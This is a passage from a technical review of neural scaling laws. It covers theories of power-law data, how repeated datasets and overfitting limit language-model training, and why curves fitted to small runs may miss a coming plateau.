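Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses percolation theory to try to explain why natural data should have a power law. Percolation theory describes how random links between neighbouring points on a grid form clusters. Each point is a possible input, and a link means the same rule works for both neighbours. A cluster is a subtask, such as writing sonnets or choosing chess moves. With few links, there are many separate clusters. Above a critical density of links, one cluster spans the whole grid. At the critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law, and on a grid with many dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k^2.

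A subtask that makes up about 1/k^2 of the data appears about once in every k^2 examples. After D examples, a learner has therefore seen about the √D largest subtasks, and the rest make up about 1/√D of the data. If the subtasks are easy to learn once the learner has seen them, the loss falls as D^−0.5.

For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis that Brill cites gives 0.37. Brill suggests that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently. The gap between these exponents and the theory's prediction could also mean that text is not close to the critical density, or that the theory does not describe text. The experiments can't settle this, because they used simulated clusters and a simple method that predicts from the nearest known example.

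The loss formula has no endpoint, although the subtasks would eventually run out on a finite grid. The last subtasks would be the smallest clusters, while the power law is an approximation for large clusters. A small sample would mostly miss the smallest clusters. A subtask that accounts for one input in a million has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among 100,000 examples.

Small eigenvalues delay learning in much the same way as rare subtasks. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, analysed networks that see each example once and adjust their weights a little each time. In the simplest version, such a network learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so the k-th direction takes k^(1 + alpha) times as long as the largest. The error then falls with the number of examples as

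D^−(alpha / (1 + alpha))

When alpha is 1, the exponent is 0.5. In the solvable model, which trains to completion on its examples, the same spectrum gives an exponent of 1. Even a perfect measurement of the spectrum would therefore not determine the exponent unless we also knew the training method.

This power law holds only over a limited range, whose end depends on the number of distinct eigenvalues. For an alpha of 1, ten times as many distinct eigenvalues make the ratio between the end and the start of the range a hundred times larger. Beyond the range the error falls exponentially, so running out of directions does not cause a plateau here either. A network that can learn only the n largest of L directions does level off, at an error proportional to 1/n^alpha − 1/L^alpha. Worschech and Rosenow checked this on CIFAR-5m, a larger collection of images similar to those in CIFAR-10, using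 artificial labels. They estimated an alpha of about 0.3, and the errors they calculated from the measured spectrum matched the training runs. There were 1,024 directions, again equal to the number of inputs.

Their nonlinear networks also showed a temporary plateau, during which all the hidden units (the network's intermediate values) compute nearly the same thing. The loss starts to fall again when the units specialise. In large networks, the time this takes grows with the square of the number of hidden units and shrinks as the number of distinct eigenvalues grows. A forecaster who sees only the plateau could easily conclude that the network has learned all it can from the data, although continuing the same run would end the plateau.

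### Predicting a language model's exponent from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* replaces the spectrum with the two properties of text described earlier, both of which roughly follow power laws. The correlation between two tokens falls as n^−c, where n is the distance between them. The uncertainty about the next token falls toward its floor as n^−h, where n is the number of preceding tokens the model sees.

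The link to dataset size is sampling noise. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if the real correlation is stronger than that, so the useful context grows as D^(1/(2c)). Combining this with the fall in uncertainty gives a loss above the floor of

L − E ∝ D^−(h / (2c))

With c = 0.88 and h = 0.325, making the useful context ten times longer takes about 58 times as many tokens and roughly halves the reducible loss.

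The test used small transformers and two text datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. TinyStories contains short, simple stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the measured exponents as 95 percent intervals from fits to the loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
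| Predicted exponent of the loss, h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the longest range fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 datasets) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 datasets) |

The predictions are close, even though the formula has no constants fitted to the relation between loss and dataset size. On TinyStories, however, the measured exponent falls as larger datasets enter the fit. The paper attributes this to the useful context approaching the longest context the models can take in, where the formula is expected to fail. If the exponent were 0.162, the middle of the last interval, a forecast based on 0.185 would be about 15 percent too low after a thousandfold increase in data.

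The prediction also depends on training. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can measure the uncertainty by counting. The paper instead estimates h from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. For WikiText, only the losses at the three shortest lengths had settled enough to use in the main estimate.

The formula also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any token within the useful context. The experiments support this for small transformers, but the paper predicts that it will fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, which would include the solvable model's random features. Other designs might do better than the formula predicts.

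Under this theory, the loss can level off in two ways. It levels off when the useful context reaches the model's maximum context length, which the developer chose and therefore knows in advance. Otherwise it approaches the floor E, which the theory does not predict. The fits are also little help in estimating E, because they treat the whole loss as a power law without first subtracting a floor.

Changes in slope may be easier to anticipate. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. The training runs stayed within the first range, so the paper used only that range's exponent. If the theory still holds at longer distances, the loss curve should change slope once the useful context passes 32 tokens or so. Counting pairs of tokens takes far less compute than training a model, so a developer with a large collection of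 text could look for such a break before training. A small sample would not be enough, because noise would hide distant correlations in the counts, as it does from the model. These experiments have not confirmed the predicted change in slope. Their useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept more than 100,000.

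## Training runs that repeat a fixed dataset

Experimenters can produce the fixed-dataset plateau deliberately by training only on a chosen set of U tokens of text and using all further compute to repeat the text or enlarge the model. Because they know U exactly, they can check a prediction of where the loss will stop falling. Such experiments have become more common because training compute is growing much faster than the amount of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, treats compute as effectively unlimited and data as the constraint.

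### Effective data and the cap on repetition

The standard formula for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats, and varied the compute and the share of repeated text. With up to four epochs, or passes through the dataset, the loss was almost the same as with fresh text. Each further epoch helped less. Later researchers have reused the team's runs of up to 64 epochs.

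Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed percentage less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data D', the amount of fresh text that would help as much:

D' = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here r is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means an r of 3. R* is a fitted constant that sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. After R* repetitions, one more is worth 37 percent as much as the same amount of fresh text. D' cannot exceed (1 + R*) × U, however large r becomes. Muennighoff and colleagues found an R* of about 15, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before, and the cap is about 16 times U.

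For a U of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Effective data as a share of tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 98% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion | 37% |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.60 trillion | 16% |

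Going from 40 to 100 epochs costs 6 trillion more tokens of training and adds only about 110 billion tokens of effective data.

In the Chinchilla formula, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, limited data adds 0.34 to the loss at 100 billion tokens. After 100 epochs, which are equivalent to 1.6 trillion fresh tokens, this penalty falls to 0.16. A forecaster who counted those epochs as 10 trillion fresh tokens would expect it to fall to 0.09. The forecast loss would then be about 0.06 too low, and more repetition would not close the gap.

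### When repetition raises the loss

In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, although in real training runs they can increase the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such runs but left most of them out when fitting their formula.

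Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the formula. They trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The datasets had between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens, and the runs lasted up to 16 epochs. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with one epoch. Then they used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were new. The difference between the actual loss and this prediction measured the cost of repetition, which was higher for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula is

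L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + r))^b + P × r × N/U

The last term is the penalty for overfitting. P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 with standard training settings. A version with four fitted constants describes the runs better. In that version, the penalty grows roughly as r^1.7, so each additional epoch increases the penalty by more than the one before.

The table compares this version with the 2023 formula for a model with 250 million parameters and a U of 200 million tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted both to the same runs and obtained an R* of 7.8.

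| Epochs | Loss by the 2023 formula | Loss with a penalty for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The two columns hardly differ up to four epochs. After that, the 2023 formula levels off, while the newer one reaches a minimum at about eight epochs. The newer formula accounts for 99 percent of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated data, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the figures are 96 percent and 84 percent.

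A developer can stop training at the minimum, so in practice overfitting still produces a plateau. Overfitting also affects how best to divide compute between model size and epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the newer formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the 2023 formula recommends 950 million parameters and seven epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger reached a perplexity of 17.7 (a loss of about 2.88), and the smaller reached 19.3 (about 2.96).

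Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers in 2023 to favour smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues, who favour larger models, trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula. The 2023 paper used constants derived from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, and these constants fit its own single-epoch runs poorly. When the constants are refitted to those single-epoch runs, the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

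### Stronger weight decay

Overfitting depends on the training settings, especially weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. This keeps the parameters small, much as the ridge penalty does in the solvable model. The usual setting is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 percent, and raising it to 3.0 by more than 95 percent.

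Strong weight decay raises the loss when there is enough fresh text. In the single-epoch fits, the constant E rose from 1.84 at the usual weight decay to 2.05 at a weight decay of 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. These runs all used the same text, so a fitted E reflects the training method as well as the irreducible loss. With 250 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 gives a lower loss than 0.1 only above about 3 × 10^18 operations, when there is enough compute to repeat the text many times.

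Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if compute were free. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard weight decay, the best loss was 3.75, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, the size of the training steps and the number of epochs together for each model. The larger models needed a weight decay about 30 times the usual value. With these settings every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

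L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore level off at 3.43. The largest model they trained was already within about 0.04 of that.

The solvable model approaches its plateau in the same way. If N is much larger than D and the latent dimension M is larger still, its loss exceeds the plateau by an amount proportional to 1/N, whatever the value of alpha. The fitted exponent of 1.02 is close to the predicted value of 1, although it was fitted to only four model sizes.

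### Ensembles of models trained on the same text

Kim and colleagues then lowered the plateau further by averaging the outputs of several models, known as an ensemble. They trained each model on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. One explanation, from an earlier theory they cite, is that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained models learn different ones.

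An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was somewhat overfitted, trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model. The table shows the estimated limit for each training method.

| Training method, with 200 million unique tokens | Lowest loss | Unique tokens the standard method would need to match it |
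|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best model found | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | about 460 million |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large | 3.17 | about 1.03 billion |

The last figure is 5.17 times the original dataset. It can't be compared directly with the cap of 16 times U in the 2023 formula, because that cap is relative to a single pass over the text, while the baseline here is the best standard run, which already repeats its data.

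Two of the three losses are extrapolations, and the last depends on several layers of fitted curves. The models that Kim and colleagues actually trained also showed an improvement, though a smaller one. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process each input. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original dataset. Its loss was 3.36, lower than the estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model trained directly. A single model could therefore reach a lower loss from those 200 million tokens than the estimated limit for direct training.

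Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger datasets of 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the combined method remained at least five times as data-efficient as the standard one. They also tried ensembles in a later training stage, starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with its original settings.

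### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens change each time the same text comes up, so repeated passes over the text differ more than they do for an autoregressive model.

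In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models, ranging from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They used datasets of 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens and trained for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

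Fitting the 2023 formula gave an R* of about 31 for the autoregressive models and 494 for the diffusion models, which would cap effective data at about 32 times U and 495 times U, respectively. Reaching the higher cap takes a lot of compute. After a single epoch at the compute-optimal model size, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65 and the autoregressive model 7.07. The compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones grows as U^2.174, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute.

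To find out why diffusion tolerates repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained autoregressive models to predict the tokens of each text in several orders. Training on more orders lowered the loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs approached that of diffusion models. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping the usual order did not help.

However, both kinds of model used the usual weight decay of 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay, using models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual setting, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. The reported diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true value, so it is uncertain which model did better with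 strong weight decay. Even so, most of diffusion's advantage at the usual setting came from poor regularization of the autoregressive model.

Random masking still helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models with strong weight decay on each text twice, once intact and once with some input tokens masked. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that at dataset sizes of 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain is modest compared with that from weight decay itself. In contrast, masking failed for Prabhudesai and colleagues, who used neither strong weight decay nor a second, intact copy of the input.

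### Repeated documents inside a larger corpus

All these experiments repeat every document the same number of times. In real collections of web text, some documents occur many times and most only once. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents that the model saw once. The other 10 percent came from a smaller pool that it saw R times. (This R is different from the fitted constant R*.) The total amount of training stayed the same, so a larger R meant a smaller pool.

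The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. The worst case was roughly 155 passes over a pool of about 4.5 million tokens for the largest model, and about 1,400 passes over about 50,000 tokens for the smallest. A few passes over a large pool did less harm, and many passes over a tiny pool generally did less harm too. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a linear regression with duplicated examples, and explain it as a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and generalizing to new ones.

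In the worst cases, the loss was typically about 3 percent higher than without repetition. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67 percent of the compute. If the repeated documents had been useless, the run would have wasted about 10 percent of its compute. It wasted about a third, so the repeated documents must have made the model worse at predicting other text. The 67 percent figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, but the peak in the loss does not.

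Counting unique tokens would not have revealed the problem. In the worst case for the largest model, about 90 percent of the tokens processed were unique, an average of 1.1 epochs. The 2023 formula, applied to that average, predicts almost no effect. To forecast the loss, a developer therefore also needs to know how the repetitions are distributed. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because near-copies and documents built from the same template can remain. Chudnovsky and colleagues tested only exact copies.

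### Predicting the plateau from smaller runs

If U and the training method stay fixed, small runs predict the losses of larger ones fairly well. Xu and colleagues fitted several formulas to runs with 100, 200 and 300 million unique tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The best formula had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for a version of the 2023 formula. The Chinchilla formula did worse because it adds separate penalties for model size and data, which implies that additional text helps small and large models equally, but in the experiments additional text helped large models more. The best formula combines the terms for model size and data in one bracket, as Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula does.

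Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, also found a simple formula for the lowest achievable loss when they adapted existing language models to find relevant passages for a search query. They trained 35 combinations of model and dataset size, using between 5,000 and 320,000 unique examples, until each had passed its lowest loss. This minimum was proportional to N^−0.16 × U^−0.21, where N is model size and U is the number of unique examples. Changing the learning rate barely affected the minimum, but tuning weight decay lowered it.

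A forecaster who knows U can therefore predict a plateau before anyone pays for the largest run, but the prediction applies only to the training method used in the small runs. This limit matters because estimates of R* vary widely. For autoregressive models, Lovelace and colleagues estimated 7.8 from their runs with normal weight decay and 14.0 from those with strong weight decay. The 2023 paper estimated about 15, but Lovelace and colleagues got 23.8 when they refitted its runs. The estimate from Prabhudesai and colleagues' runs is about 31. These values imply that effective data is capped at about 9 to 32 times U, or 0.9 to 3.2 trillion tokens for a dataset of 100 billion unique tokens.

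Improvements in training are harder to foresee than the effect of repeating the same method. A forecaster who had measured the standard plateau, a loss of 3.75 on 200 million tokens, could not have derived the later estimate of 3.17 from those runs. The forecast would have been too pessimistic because new methods lowered the loss. A forecast based on a compute trend that ignores the data limit is too optimistic. These errors could partly cancel, but they need not be the same size.

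### The distance to frontier scale

All of the experiments since 2023 are small. The largest dataset that Kim and colleagues repeated when pretraining from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion in 2022, nearly 900 times as many. Lovelace and colleagues' largest comparison used 3 × 10^19 operations per run, about a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Kim and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute, which would multiply that gap by about 250 between 2022 and 2026. Xu and colleagues call their scale small relative to frontier pretraining, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at that scale.

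Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every unique token in the smallest dataset, whereas Chinchilla had twenty tokens for every parameter. Overfitting is much less severe with so much text per parameter, so the large gains from strong weight decay may not carry over to a model like Chinchilla unless its developer repeats the data many times or makes the model much larger.

The extrapolation is uncertain because Lovelace and colleagues' formulas disagree about whether repetition would help a larger model. Suppose a developer trained a model of Chinchilla's size for four epochs on 1.4 trillion unique tokens, with standard weight decay. If repeated tokens were as good as new ones, the additional epochs would lower the loss by about 0.014. The formula with one constant for overfitting subtracts only about 0.003 from this gain, so repetition would still help. The formula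 with four constants subtracts about 0.033, so the three repetitions would leave the model worse off than a single pass. Both formulas fit the small runs well, accounting for 95 and 99 percent of the variation among those with repeated data.

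## Fitting curves to small training runs: can the bend be seen before it comes?

Researchers who repeat a fixed dataset can predict its plateau because their experiments include the data limit. A forecaster usually has only a formula and the losses from a few small runs, each a single pass over fresh text. Whether those losses contain any sign of a plateau depends on how gradually it sets in. A floor that acts at every scale bends the curve slightly from the start, so accurate enough measurements can reveal it, but a limit that takes effect only beyond the largest run may leave no trace in the losses.

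### Two curves that agree over a hundredfold range

Let n be the scale of a run relative to the smallest one, and consider two possible loss curves:

Curve A: L = 2n^−0.10

Curve B: L = 0.5 + 1.5n^−0.147

Curve A falls towards zero. Curve B can never go below 0.5.

| n | Curve A | Curve B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | equal |
| 10 | 1.589 | 1.569 | 1.2% lower |
| 100 | 1.262 | 1.262 | 0.03% higher |
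| 10^4 | 0.796 | 0.887 | 11% higher |
| 10^6 | 0.502 | 0.697 | 39% higher |

If the largest run is at n = 100, the curves never differ by more than about 1.2 percent within the data. The forecaster's task is harder because they don't have curve A for comparison. If B is true and they fit a pure power law, the fitted line shifts down towards the middle points, and the largest remaining error is only about 0.6 percent. The errors do form a pattern, with losses above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking for such patterns, since they can mean the formula is missing something.

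### How noise moves the estimated floor

Three runs are enough to calculate a floor. If y1, y2 and y3 are the losses at n = 1, 10 and 100, a curve made of a floor plus a power law passes through all three only if the floor is

E = (y1 × y3 − y2^2) / (y1 + y3 − 2 × y2)

For curve B this gives 0.5, the correct value. But the numerator and denominator are only 0.062 and 0.124, each a small difference between much larger numbers, so a slight error in one run changes the result a lot. The table shows the effect of an error in the middle run alone.

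| Error in the loss at n = 10 | Estimated floor | Forecast at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% too high | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0.5% too high | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5% too low | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1% too low | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Real runs contain errors of this kind. Two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses because their random starting values and data order differ. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied four published collections of scaling runs and noted that each point comes from a single run, so the collections do not show how large this noise is. The errors of fitted formulas give a rough upper estimate, since they include both the noise and the formula's own error. In the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula missed runs inside the fitted range by about 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

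With noise of 0.5 percent per run and one run at each of the three sizes, the bend in curve B is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence. At 0.2 percent noise, it is five times the standard error, and the forecaster could be confident of it. At 2 percent, it would take about 16 runs at each size for the bend to reach twice its standard error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) advises repeating small runs with different seeds and holding some scales back to test the fit. Weng also treats fitting as a separate problem and illustrates it with a toy simulation.

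Noise affects the forecast much less if the forecaster already knows the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that the fit is then an ordinary straight line on logarithmic axes, where errors at the ends of the range matter most. With runs at n = 1, 10 and 100, a 0.5 percent error in the largest run changes the forecast at n = 10^6 by about 1.4 percent, while the choice between curves A and B changes it by 39 percent. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the assumption about the floor rather than the measured slope.

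Even a forecaster who was certain of the bend could not conclude that there is a floor. Consider a third curve, which is the sum of two power laws:

Curve C: L = 0.82n^−0.03 + 1.18n^−0.167

Curve C agrees with curve B to within 0.1 percent from n = 1 to 100 and gives 0.66 at n = 10^6. But C has no floor, and by n = 10^12 it has fallen to 0.37, well below B's floor. Distinguishing B from C would take far more accurate runs or much larger ones.

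### Chinchilla's floor: 1.69 or 1.82

The best-known estimate of a floor in language modelling changed when other researchers refitted the same formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, so they reconstructed 240 usable training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. Their fit raised the estimate of the floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82 (standard error 0.03), and the estimate of the exponent for data from 0.28 to 0.37.

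They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the remaining improvements so small that the software searching for the best constants stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the penalty for limited data by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

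The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500. The new constants are also more credible because they imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what the Chinchilla model used, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

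The two fits are a real example of the problem of curves A and B. The next table gives the loss each predicts for an infinitely large model, using the unrounded original constants. The runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens.

| Training tokens | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |
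| 10 trillion | 1.775 | 1.854 |
| No limit | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The predictions are nearly identical at 10 billion tokens but differ by 0.08 at 10 trillion, about as much as the gain the original constants predict from increasing the data from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens. The standard error of 0.03 does not account for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys many such studies and warns that the equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it.

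### Different fits of equal quality

Better software would not remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula to four collections of between 81 and 149 runs, including Chinchilla's own and those for Meta's Llama 3. For each collection, they searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. They call this a Rashomon effect, a statistical term for very different models that explain the same data about equally well.

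The differences in loss are smaller. With the original Chinchilla exponents, 14 times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, and 146 times more cuts it by a little over half. Part of the spread also comes from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had 2 to 180 percent more error, by the usual measure, than the best possible fits.

To isolate the remaining ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei made an artificial example with ten runs and 2 percent noise. They fitted a floor plus a power law, using a search method guaranteed to find practically the best fit. Two fits of nearly identical quality still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. At 300 times the largest run, every fit within 1 percent of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24.

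The true loss at the same point was about 0.045, outside this range. The data came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops partway from 0.47 to 0.33. The fitted formula can represent a slowdown only as the approach to a floor, so the fit represented the change of slope that way. Even the best fit missed the ten points by about 6 percent on average, several times more than the noise could explain. A forecaster who had repeated a few runs to measure the noise would have had good reason to reject the formula before using it.

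### A bend beyond the largest run

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the slope to change. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^−c0 × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as the amount of data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, the slope of y − a is −c0 well before the break at d and −(c0 + c1) well after it. A small f makes the break sharp. Each further break adds a bracket with three more constants.

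The formula can describe a plateau that small runs do not reveal. Take curve A and add a break at n = 10^4, with an f of 0.5 and a c1 of −0.10:

L = 2n^−0.10 × (1 + (n/10^4)^2)^0.05

This curve levels off at about 0.80, while curve A continues to 0.50 at n = 10^6. The two differ by 0.0005 percent at n = 100, and by 0.05 percent at n = 1,000, which is ten times the largest run. No realistic number of repeated runs would reveal the difference, even though this break is fairly gentle and a sharper one would make the early difference smaller still.

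Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others by fitting each to the smaller runs in a set and scoring its predictions for the larger ones. Theirs gave the best prediction on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the next best formula. Most of these tests, however, included data from around a break, so they are evidence that a flexible formula helps a forecaster once the bend has begun to show.

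In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only with data from runs of at least 720 examples, even after averaging over a thousand runs at each size. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed data up to about 415 examples. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that is far enough beyond the largest run. The break in this experiment was an improvement, but the same reasoning applies to a plateau.

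Running out of text produces this kind of hidden term. The overfitting penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted is zero in a single-pass run, so its size can't be estimated from such runs, however many there are. The constant R* in the effective-data formula also has no effect in single-pass runs.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) proposes a statistical method that gives a range of possible curves instead of a single one, which represents the uncertainty better. But if the data contain no trace of a break, any probability the method assigns to one must come from its starting assumptions.

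### Where extrapolation has worked

Despite these problems, laboratories have often predicted large runs accurately. OpenAI forecast the performance of GPT-4 from experiments that used 0.1 percent of its compute. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst.

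Including a floor can also improve a forecast, even if nobody can be sure the floor is real. Caballero and colleagues' comparison covers five language models with 17 million to 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on increasing amounts of text. Predictions from a pure power law differed from the held-out losses by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a constant as the floor reduced the errors to between 0.03 and 0.17 percent. The curves were smooth enough for the bend to improve the forecast, at least over the distance tested.

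Errors usually grow as a formula is extrapolated further beyond the range it was fitted to. On a collection of runs called Farseer, *Skaling* reports that the Chinchilla formula had an error of 0.77 percent inside the fitted range and 2.46 percent far outside it. *Skaling* proposes a formula that joins the penalties for model size and data in one bracket, as Kaplan and colleagues' does. Its error on the same runs was 0.41 percent inside the range and 2.32 percent far outside it, a clear improvement inside but only a slight one far outside. Caballero's later *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) combines several inputs differently, and includes an accurate extrapolation to values ten times larger in more than one input at once.

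The longest of these tests with published runs is Delphi, from the open Marin Project. The project fitted its law to 81 runs, checked it on seven larger ones with up to about 300 times as much compute, and reported that the extrapolation worked. Delphi is also one of the four collections in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fit equally well but diverge when extrapolated that far. The successful forecast is good evidence for the project's chosen law, but the small runs alone had not ruled out the alternatives.

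These successes are mostly in predicting loss. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of the cases it examined.

The particle-physics and Delphi tests also used the same data source at every run size. This matters because different sources can have different curves. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a text collection and found that removing duplicates, filtering, and rewriting text with a language model all changed how the loss scales. If a developer runs short of good web pages and turns to weaker or rewritten text, its models' loss can therefore depart from the earlier curve even if the token count keeps growing.

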